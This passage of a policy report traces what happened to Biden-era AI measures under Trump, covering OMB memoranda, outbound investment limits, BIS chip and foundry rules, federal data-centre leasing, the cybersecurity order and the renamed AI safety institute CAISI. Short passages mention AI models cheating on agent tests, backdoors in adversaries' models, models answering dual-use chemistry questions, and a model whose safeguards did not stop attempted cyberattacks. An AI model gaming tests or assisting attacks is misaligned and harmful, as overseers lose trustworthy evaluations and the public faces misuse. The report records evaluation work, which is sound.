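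The review covered only actions taken "pursuant to" Order 14110, Biden's 2023 AI order. It did not cover the diffusion rule, which BIS had issued under the Export Control Reform Act, even though BIS had taken the rule's 10²⁶ threshold for model weights from the 2023 order. Nor did it cover Biden's order on data centres or the international network, which rested on a joint statement with other governments. Trump could still cancel any of these measures, but an official first had to single it out and make a case against it, whereas work done under Order 14110 came up for review automatically. NSM-25 was the most exposed of the late measures because Biden had commissioned it in the 2023 order and it also fell within the separate review of national security memoranda.

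Trump set no deadline for the review. He gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an AI action plan, and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two of its memoranda.

### The regulatory freeze

Trump had also frozen new regulations on 20 January. *Taking Stock of the Trump Administration’s Regulatory Freeze* (2025), a law-firm alert, called the move unsurprising, since earlier presidents had issued similar instructions when they took office. The White House's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025) gave agencies three instructions:

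- not to propose or issue any rule until an official appointed or designated by Trump had approved it;
- to withdraw any rule that they had sent to the Federal Register but that it had not yet printed;
- to *consider* delaying the start of recent rules by 60 days, to allow time for review.

Read literally, the last instruction covered any rule "published in the Federal Register", including those already in force, whose start dates agencies could no longer postpone. Matthew Vaeth, the budget office's acting director, narrowed it the same day in *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (2025), which told agencies to look for published rules that had "not yet taken effect".

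The diffusion rule took effect on 13 January, a week before the freeze, so the freeze did not cover it, even though compliance was not required until later. Agencies usually leave at least 30 days between publishing a rule and putting it into force. If BIS had done so, the rule could have been delayed. Vaeth complained that Biden's officials had "hastily published" one last edition of the Federal Register on 19 January, dated 21 January, and he told agencies that the freeze applied to the rules in it. The diffusion rule had been printed a few days earlier and was not among them.

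The freeze did apply to the unfinished reporting rule. Even if BIS had wanted to complete it without Order 14110, it would have needed approval from a Trump appointee.

### The government's own use of AI

The two memoranda that Trump wanted revised came from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, and told civilian agencies how to use and buy AI.

In March 2024, Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, had signed *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum that set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to follow these practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

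Young extended these rules to contractors in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), which she signed on 24 September. Agencies had to identify their contracts for high-risk AI by 1 November and make them comply by 1 December. According to the law firm Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024), the budget office released the memorandum on 3 October and based it on the 2023 order and the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law.

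That second basis limited what Trump's officials could do. Russell Vought, the new budget director, replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. He acknowledged in a footnote to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required him to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so he could rewrite Young's text but not withdraw it without a replacement. Under the same law, both versions require agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. The 2022 law requires the yearly public lists of AI uses. But Vought also kept some provisions that came from Biden's order, including the chief AI officer at every agency.

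The table compares the two memoranda on use.

| Requirement | Young, March 2024 | Vought, April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers and yearly public lists of AI uses | Required | Required | Kept |
| Name for risky uses | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" | Merged and renamed |
| Impact assessment, testing, independent review, monitoring, staff training, human oversight | Required | Required | Kept, with less detail |
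| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate | Kept |
| Waivers by the chief AI officer | Allowed, with publication | Allowed, with publication | Kept |
| Consulting the public | Agencies must consult affected communities | Agencies must let users and the public give feedback | Weakened |
| Testing for worse performance on some demographic groups | Required | Not required | Dropped |
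| Telling people when AI led to a decision against them | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Choosing a human instead of AI | Where practicable | In pilot projects only, when possible | Mostly dropped |
| Exemption for small pilot projects | None | Yes, if the chief AI officer approves | New |
| Deadline for minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 | Put back 16 months |

Most of the requirements Vought dropped had protected individuals. If an agency's software wrongly flagged someone's benefit claim as fraudulent, Young's rules normally required the agency to tell the claimant that AI had led to the decision. Vought's rules still let the claimant ask for a human review, but they don't require the agency to mention the software. This makes an appeal less useful, because the claimant may not know what went wrong.

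Young had required agencies to measure whether an AI system worked less well for some groups and to correct harmful differences. Vought asked them to describe any data on legally protected groups, plan for problems such as unlawful discrimination and watch for breaches of civil rights law. That law had not changed, but agencies no longer had to compare how well a system worked for different groups, which was the test most likely to reveal a breach.

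Vought also made it easier for agencies to avoid the minimum practices. Both memoranda list uses that agencies must presume to be risky, such as facial recognition by police. Under Young's memorandum, only the chief AI officer could exempt a listed system, after a written risk assessment, and had to report the decision to the budget office within 30 days. Vought let any appropriate official do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. He also shortened the list. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) reports that it no longer mentioned election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent.

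Young's general rules on buying AI barely came into use. They applied to contracts advertised from 23 March 2025, 180 days after she signed them, and Vought replaced them 11 days later with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). According to Brookings, his version applied to contracts advertised from October, so for about six months neither set seems to have covered ordinary new purchases. Vought kept Young's aims of encouraging competition and avoiding dependence on one supplier, and added a preference for American AI. He also barred suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Young had already recommended such terms in March 2024, although Brookings treated the ban as new.

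In a fact sheet republished by the Benton Institute as *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, the White House claimed that the new memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change. The texts mostly support Brookings, since an official who had set up a testing programme under Young could continue it under Vought. But Brookings did not mention the removal of the duties to notify people and let them opt out, which was the main change for the public.

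Timing may help explain why so much survived. Young's main deadlines fell before the inauguration, and at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024. By April 2025 the offices, lists and procedures existed, and scrapping them would have taken more work than keeping them. There is little sign that Young planned this, since she set the December deadline in March 2024, when Biden was still running for re-election.

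### Still in force on 30 April 2025

The main AI measures from Biden's last months were still in place, apart from Young's memorandum on buying AI:

- **24 October 2024:** the national security memorandum and its companion framework.
- **16 November 2024:** the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons.
- **20 November 2024:** the international network, with the United States still a member, and the TRAINS Taskforce.
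- **December 2024 and January 2025:** BIS's rules on chip supply.
- **2 January 2025:** limits on American investment in Chinese technology.
- **13 January 2025:** the diffusion rule, with 15 days left before companies had to comply.
- **14 January 2025:** the order on data centres, which Trump revoked on 23 July, according to the legal database CounselStack.
- **16 January 2025:** the order on cybersecurity.

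## Chip-supply rules, investment limits and two executive orders, from late 2024 to 2026

Five less noticed measures from Biden's last three months were also still in force at the end of April 2025. Congress has since written the limits on investment in Chinese technology into law. BIS has kept its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment and tightened its rule on chip factories. Trump revoked Biden's order on data centres and cut most of the AI provisions from Biden's order on cybersecurity.

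### Limits on investment in Chinese technology

In August 2023, Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese technology companies in Executive Order 14105. He cited the intangible benefits that American investors bring along with their money, including management advice, introductions to other investors and a better reputation. The Treasury Department issued the rule setting these limits on 28 October 2024, eight days before the election, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. As with NSM-25, an order from 2023 explains the timing better than the election does.

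The rule applies to Americans, and to foreign companies they control, when they invest in Chinese firms working on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. It prohibits some deals and requires investors to notify Treasury of others. Nearly all quantum deals are banned, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). For AI, Treasury banned investment in developers of systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and in developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order on AI), or 10²⁴ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Investors only had to notify Treasury of deals involving certain less powerful systems.

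Investors have to work out for themselves which category a deal belongs to, because Treasury does not approve deals in advance, and they risk a penalty if they get it wrong. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. That count is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because an investor who drops a prohibited deal has nothing to report.

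At first the programme was based only on Biden's order, so Trump could have ended it by revoking the order. Congress had failed to put investment limits into law in December 2024, when Trump backed a spending bill without them. But in a February 2025 memorandum on investment, Trump said his administration was reviewing Biden's order and would consider extending the limits to more industries.

Congress succeeded a year later, when the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence policy act for fiscal 2026. It added a new title to the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to demand reports from AI developers. Treasury's press release, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), explains that the Treasury secretary must now issue regulations banning some deals and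 requiring notice of others. The regulations cover five sectors: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at at least five times the speed of sound. The secretary sets the technical limits and can add other technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment. A future administration could therefore weaken the programme by setting lenient limits, but only Congress can abolish it.

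On 22 October 2026, Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the act. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes them as a major expansion. The table lists the main changes.

| | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds others, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba |
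| Sectors | AI, semiconductors, quantum technology | Adds supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology |
| AI developers | Ban or notification, depending on use and training compute | Ban, whatever the system |
| Robots | "Control of robotic systems" left undefined | AI includes anything that runs on a model, such as robots, drones and self-driving vehicles |
| Firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | No special treatment | Deals that would need only a notification become prohibited |
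| American executives at foreign companies | Must not direct prohibited deals | Must also notify Treasury of notifiable deals they knowingly direct |

Rhodium Group attributes the end of the compute thresholds to the speed of technological change, which makes it hard to identify advanced models by any single figure. A flat ban is also easier to apply, since an investor no longer has to determine how much computing power a Chinese start-up used. But the ban would also cover many companies of little military importance, such as a maker of warehouse robots.

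The proposal would also cover some companies that have moved their legal home out of China. Its new definitions would count a company as Chinese if a Chinese person or government body could direct its management, or if its main business activities were in China. Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an investment by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, in Manus, an AI start-up that had moved its legal home from China to Singapore. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

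Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Biden's rule remains in force until then.

Support in Congress best explains why the programme lasted. Rhodium Group traces the act to the House committee on China and argues that the act forced the administration to review and update the rule. Agreement in Congress about China made the act possible, but without the act, that agreement might not have protected the programme from Trump's search for deals with Beijing. Some companies had taken those talks as a sign that they could form partnerships with Chinese firms again. Congress was not responsible for all of the programme's growth, however. For example, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chose to add biotechnology, which Congress had not listed.

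### High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment

On 2 December 2024 BIS put into force a rule meant to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. It covered the fastest kind of memory and chipmaking machines, both of which Chinese companies still bought largely from abroad.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and exchanges data with it very quickly. Running a large AI model requires constantly moving its weights in and out of memory, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory was made by three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. BIS required a licence to send it to China if it could move more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its area, a limit that every type then in production exceeded.

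For equipment, BIS relied heavily on a foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this power to more chipmaking machines, including those containing chips that could not have been made without American technology. The strictest version applied to 16 companies that BIS suspected of helping China make advanced chips. A factory in Malaysia that built an etching machine containing such chips could need an American licence to sell it to one of those companies. BIS exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

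BIS also made clear that a supplier needs the same permission to send a licence key for chip-design software as to send the software itself. The software stops working without a valid key, so the requirement meant that a Chinese customer could not keep restricted software running just by renewing its keys.

Six weeks later, BIS corrected part of the rule. Since 2022 it had restricted supplies to factories making DRAM, the ordinary memory chips that go into high-bandwidth stacks, of the "18 nanometre half-pitch" generation or better. In December it replaced that label with measurements from an industry roadmap. But the roadmap described a theoretical chip, and real chips of that generation stored less data in the same space, so some factories that BIS wanted to restrict would not have been covered. BIS therefore raised the limit on memory cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres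 and lowered the limit on density from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre.

Companies had to comply with the main controls by 31 December 2024, almost three weeks before Trump's inauguration, but there is little sign that BIS chose the date to protect the rule from him. The December rule continued a series that began in October 2022, and BIS described it as a response to China's continuing efforts to build an independent chip industry.

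The series continued under Trump. The law firm Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a review from April, treated rules from Biden's last weeks and Trump's first weeks as parts of the same expansion of export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows that high-bandwidth memory still has its own entry on the control list.

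The rule's legal form offered it almost no protection, so agreement on China is the best explanation for its survival. But that agreement has limits. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get permission to sell China some finished AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. An official who wants Chinese companies to keep buying American processors can support those sales and still refuse to supply the machines that would help China replace those processors. This may be why the equipment controls have been steadier than the chip controls.

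### Chips that BIS presumes are restricted

Most companies that design advanced chips pay a specialist factory, or foundry, to make them. Another firm may then join the finished pieces of silicon and enclose them, a step called packaging. The foundry has to know whether a chip is powerful enough to need an export licence, but the customer knows far more about the design.

In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described how customers could exploit this. They could understate a chip's performance, and their contracts might forbid the foundry to examine the design. They could also order fairly modest pieces of silicon and have a packaging firm combine them into a much more powerful chip. BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more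 than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. It had since learned that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, inside an AI processor from Huawei, a company TSMC was not allowed to supply.

BIS published the foundry rule on 16 January 2025. It reverses the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a processor or other logic chip with a "16/14 nanometre" process or a more advanced one, BIS presumes that it is a restricted chip for data centres. The foundry or packaging firm then needs whatever licence such a chip would require, unless it can use one of three ways out:

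- **A trusted designer.** BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Intel. It also accepted "authorised" designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in a long list of mostly allied countries. They could not have a parent company in China or another embargoed country, and the foundry had to report on them to BIS every quarter.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
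- **Packaging by an approved firm.** One of 24 firms named by BIS packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number that its process can fit into a square millimetre, so nobody has to count them or read the design. If a process can fit 100 million, a piece of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors and passes. Two such pieces in one package count as 50 billion and fail, which is why BIS cares who does the packaging. The number of transistors is only a rough guide to performance, but a foundry can check it, whereas it often cannot check a customer's claims about performance.

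BIS meant the "authorised" category to be temporary. A designer could stay in it after 13 April 2026 only by applying for full approval, and then for no more than 180 days. A few days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. BIS said companies needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the delay to produce about 20 more approved designers. A company that applies on the last day can remain authorised until late June 2027.

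In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed both packaging routes for many designers, in the same rule that repealed the diffusion rule. BIS cited a need for oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The change affects designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and designers whose parent company is headquartered in any of these, according to a Korean trade press article (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). These designers can now avoid the presumption only by becoming trusted designers.

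Chinese companies cannot get approval, because BIS does not accept designers with a Chinese parent. Before November, a Chinese firm could have a chip with 20 billion transistors made abroad without a licence if an approved firm packaged it. It now generally needs a licence even for a chip that is far too weak to train a large model. A genuine start-up in Singapore can apply for approval but must wait for a committee of American officials to vet it. Concern was also reported in South Korea, where Samsung and five other companies are on the list of approved packaging firms. Smaller designers without approval had been the main users of the packaging route, so the Korean firms could lose their orders.

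The repeal of the diffusion rule also limited the presumption's effect. BIS had written the two rules to work together, so that a chip presumed to be for data centres would need a licence anywhere in the world. The presumption now matters only where BIS still requires a licence for such chips, mainly for shipments to the countries of concern, the five additional countries, and companies anywhere with a Chinese parent company.

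BIS kept the foundry rule and repealed the diffusion rule because of whom each one burdened. Their legal form doesn't explain it, since both were interim final rules under the same act, printed in the Federal Register a day apart. The diffusion rule had angered Nvidia, Oracle and friendly governments. The foundry rule gave the largest American designers a way to comply, and BIS noted that designers in Taiwan and the listed countries supplied the vast majority of foundries' revenue. Foundries had also asked for clearer instructions. Most of the burden fell on Chinese companies and on small designers with little influence in Washington.

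Republicans in Congress also wanted more pressure on China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". After the change in January, that was true only of the very best chips. Republicans could disagree about which chips to sell China openly and still agree that Chinese companies should not get chips by deception. Together, industry interest and this narrower agreement explain the rule's survival better than general hostility to China.

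### Federal land for data centres

Biden's order of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, was meant to speed up construction of very large data centres in the United States. Developers were struggling to find sites with enough electricity and to get permits for power plants and transmission lines. The government could lease them federal land, some of it already well supplied with power.

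Under the order, the Defense and Energy departments were each to look for at least three suitable sites by 28 February 2025, invite proposals by 31 March and choose developers by 30 June. Construction was to start by 1 January 2026, and the data centres were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. Developers had to pay all the costs and bring enough new clean power to match their needs. Biden also set requirements for security, builders' pay and working conditions, and the use of some American-made chips.

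Trump left the order in force for six months, and the Energy Department went ahead with the idea. On 3 April 2025 it named 16 possible sites and asked companies how they would develop them. It hoped construction would begin by the end of that year and data centres would be operating by the end of 2027, much as Biden had planned. But it was already behind his timetable, under which developers would have been preparing their bids by April.

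On 23 July, Trump revoked Biden's order in one of his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The next day the Energy Department chose four sites:

- Idaho National Laboratory, in Idaho;
- the Oak Ridge Reservation, in Tennessee;
- the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, in Kentucky;
- the Savannah River Site, in South Carolina.

All four sites have long histories in nuclear research, uranium enrichment or weapons production. The department said it would invite private companies to build data centres and power plants there. The Pentagon's half of the plan also continued, and in October 2025 the Air Force offered developers about 3,100 acres at five bases.

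Trump's order dropped Biden's clean-power requirement and promoted gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, a change in energy policy that Shaw had predicted. It also dropped Biden's labour conditions. It directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews and to consider loans, grants and tax incentives, whereas Biden had expected developers to cover their own costs. To qualify, a project normally needed at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand.

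The order was easy to revoke, but the leasing programme did not depend on it, because the Energy Department owned the land and already had legal power to lease it. Industry interest best explains why the programme continued. Developers wanted sites with power, and both presidents wanted them to build in the United States. China gave both presidents an argument for moving quickly, but the choice between solar panels and gas turbines was a dispute about energy policy, which each president settled by executive order.

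### AI in the cybersecurity order

On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed the executive order *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity*. One section directed agencies to protect AI systems and to use AI to find weaknesses and detect attacks. Most of the order concerned other subjects, such as the security of software the government buys.

Trump amended the order on 6 June 2025. His version, *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, kept only some of the original measures. The table shows what happened to the AI provisions.

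| Biden's provision | After June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pilot programme using AI to defend energy infrastructure | Cut |
| Pentagon programme using advanced AI models for cyber defence | Cut |
| Funding priority for large new sets of labelled data for research on cyber defence | Cut |
| Opening existing research data to academics | Kept, with a deadline of 1 November 2025 |
| Research priority for secure AI design, the safety of AI-written code and responses to AI incidents | Cut |
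| Handling flaws in AI software through agencies' normal systems for tracking security weaknesses | Kept, with a deadline of 1 November 2025 |

The amendment gave agencies four and a half more months to complete the two surviving tasks, which had been due on 15 June, nine days after the amendment. The second task required the Pentagon, the Homeland Security Department and the intelligence agencies to record and report security incidents involving AI, and to share the technical signs that an attacker had broken into an AI system.

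The White House said it was redirecting the AI work towards managing vulnerabilities "rather than censorship", an odd description given that the provisions it cut dealt with power grids, research data and secure code. The choices in the table seem better explained, and more simply, by the resources each task required. Trump kept the tasks that agencies could do with data and procedures they already had, and cut those that called for new programmes or research money. Agencies could still do the cut work on their own initiative, but without a presidential deadline they had less reason to put it ahead of other spending.

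The order's legal form made these cuts easy, and no company had much to gain by fighting them. The energy pilot had not started, because Biden had tied its start to the end of a government competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The final took place in August 2025, two months after Trump removed the pilot.

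## The US institute and the international network, 2025 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute still exists under its third name, and the international network under its second, although no statute or treaty protected either when Trump took office. The institute still tests AI models, and the network still works on how to test them. However, Britain now coordinates the network, and other agencies lead some of the US government's most sensitive testing.

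### Early 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. The institute took no part in that month's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). It narrowly avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. The Trump administration also proposed a smaller budget for NIST, the institute's parent body.

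The institute still took on new work, announcing a research agreement in February with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Support in both parties probably helped it survive, as did its small size and lack of regulatory power, which gave companies little reason to want it closed.

### From AISI to CAISI

On 29 May 2025, Axios reported a plan to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Under an early draft of the press release, it would keep most of its responsibilities, including international work. Five days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials seem to have dropped the word "safety" at a late stage.

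According to MeriTalk, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But he also said CAISI would make sure commercial AI remained secure. Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, whose organisation had campaigned to keep the institute, was more positive. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he described the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

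The table compares the institute's role in late 2024 with the mission now set out on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page's title is the centre's newest name.

| Subject | Late 2024 | Current mission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations with companies | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | Industry's primary contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
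| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Test whether models could help an attacker | Lead unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Models that behave maliciously on their own | Test for this | Not listed as a risk to focus on, except for covert behaviour in adversaries' systems | Narrowed |
| Guidance for developers | Measure dangers and check safeguards | Measure and improve security; help industry write voluntary standards | Kept, with more emphasis on security |
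| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess adversaries' systems for weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence | New |
| International work | Chair a network developing shared tests | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; seek US dominance of standards | Changed |

CAISI can still study models that act against their users' wishes, because the risks on its list are only examples. Its research blog has discussed models that cheat on tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. But CAISI is small and has to choose what to study, and its mission now directs it towards misuse by people and threats from China.

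The international work has changed more. CAISI can pursue Kelly's aim of compatible tests while also trying to get other countries to adopt American methods, but its foreign partners have less reason to treat it as a neutral technical body.

### Agreements with companies

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntary testing agreements with the institute before Trump took office, and CAISI later made agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section describing the three later agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

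The agreement with Scale AI took 20 months to produce a public result. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals. Experts wrote questions with both harmless and harmful uses, because earlier tests had mostly used openly dangerous requests. DualChem was meant to measure how much a model could help a novice and whether the model judged the risk sensibly.

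Scale AI ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Researchers expected the models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question.

Those accuracy figures do not measure how many people could make a chemical weapon with a model's help, since answering questions is easier than laboratory work. The finding on refusals is more useful to developers because it identifies a specific fault in the safeguards. Scale AI kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. The government chose chemistry as the subject, which fits both the testing priorities in Biden's 2024 memorandum and CAISI's current mission.

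### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known publications are about Chinese models. Its first report on DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, identified security weaknesses, and it published another, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump had directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate.

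In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a working attack from a known software flaw. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The institutes did not name the American models.

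The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, so a low score is only partly reassuring. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's supervision, whereas an American company can cut off a customer who misuses its more capable system.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 brought more agencies into the testing of frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order followed Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, an ability that could help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them.

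Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, set out the new division of labour in a letter to the White House. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Klare (2026) adds in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the NSA could decide when a system was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could voluntarily submit such models for review before release.

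The order called for up to 30 days of government access before a wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. Developers could refuse, as they could under Biden.

Biden had also given classified cyber tests to the NSA, in October 2024, but he had made the institute the main contact for companies that wanted their models tested before release. Some of Trump's officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, Gizmodo reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Later that week, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum and moved military and intelligence testing further towards defence agencies.

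CAISI's part in the new review process remains unclear. Transformer reported in July that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The deadline for setting up the process passed at the end of that month, and a group of Democratic senators then asked the White House to explain how it was assessing models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents on the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

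### The halt in publishing

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo relayed the report and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government.

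There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of a model's capabilities may also show an attacker how to use them. Budd accepted that the NSA had a central role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings helped outside researchers and made American businesses aware of unsafe Chinese models.

The pause was only partial. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the newspaper report, and NIST lists that assessment among its public updates. The Kimi K3 results followed on 23 July. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the latest evaluations no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, even though the AI Action Plan had asked for that research. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether,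 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Both known exceptions from the summer concerned Chinese models. Officials may have been more willing to publicise a foreign competitor's weaknesses than those of American companies, but two cases are too few to show that this was a policy.

### Leadership, money and influence

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report by The Hill that attributed Burns's removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason. The Hill reported that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but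 Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also took charge of CAISI, which still had no permanent head in November.

Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brought its annual funding to about $15 million. Transformer estimated that the British institute had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, but that figure seems to leave out the loan.

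The difference may help explain why Britain's AISI appears to find more problems in American models than CAISI does. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found others that the companies or the government kept private.

CAISI also had little influence on the government's major AI decisions of 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which blocked access to them, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Fall was briefed on Mythos and Fable, and CAISI seems to have tested one model days before it went offline. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between senior officials, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. When the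 White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, CAISI was not among the agencies it named, according to PYMNTS.

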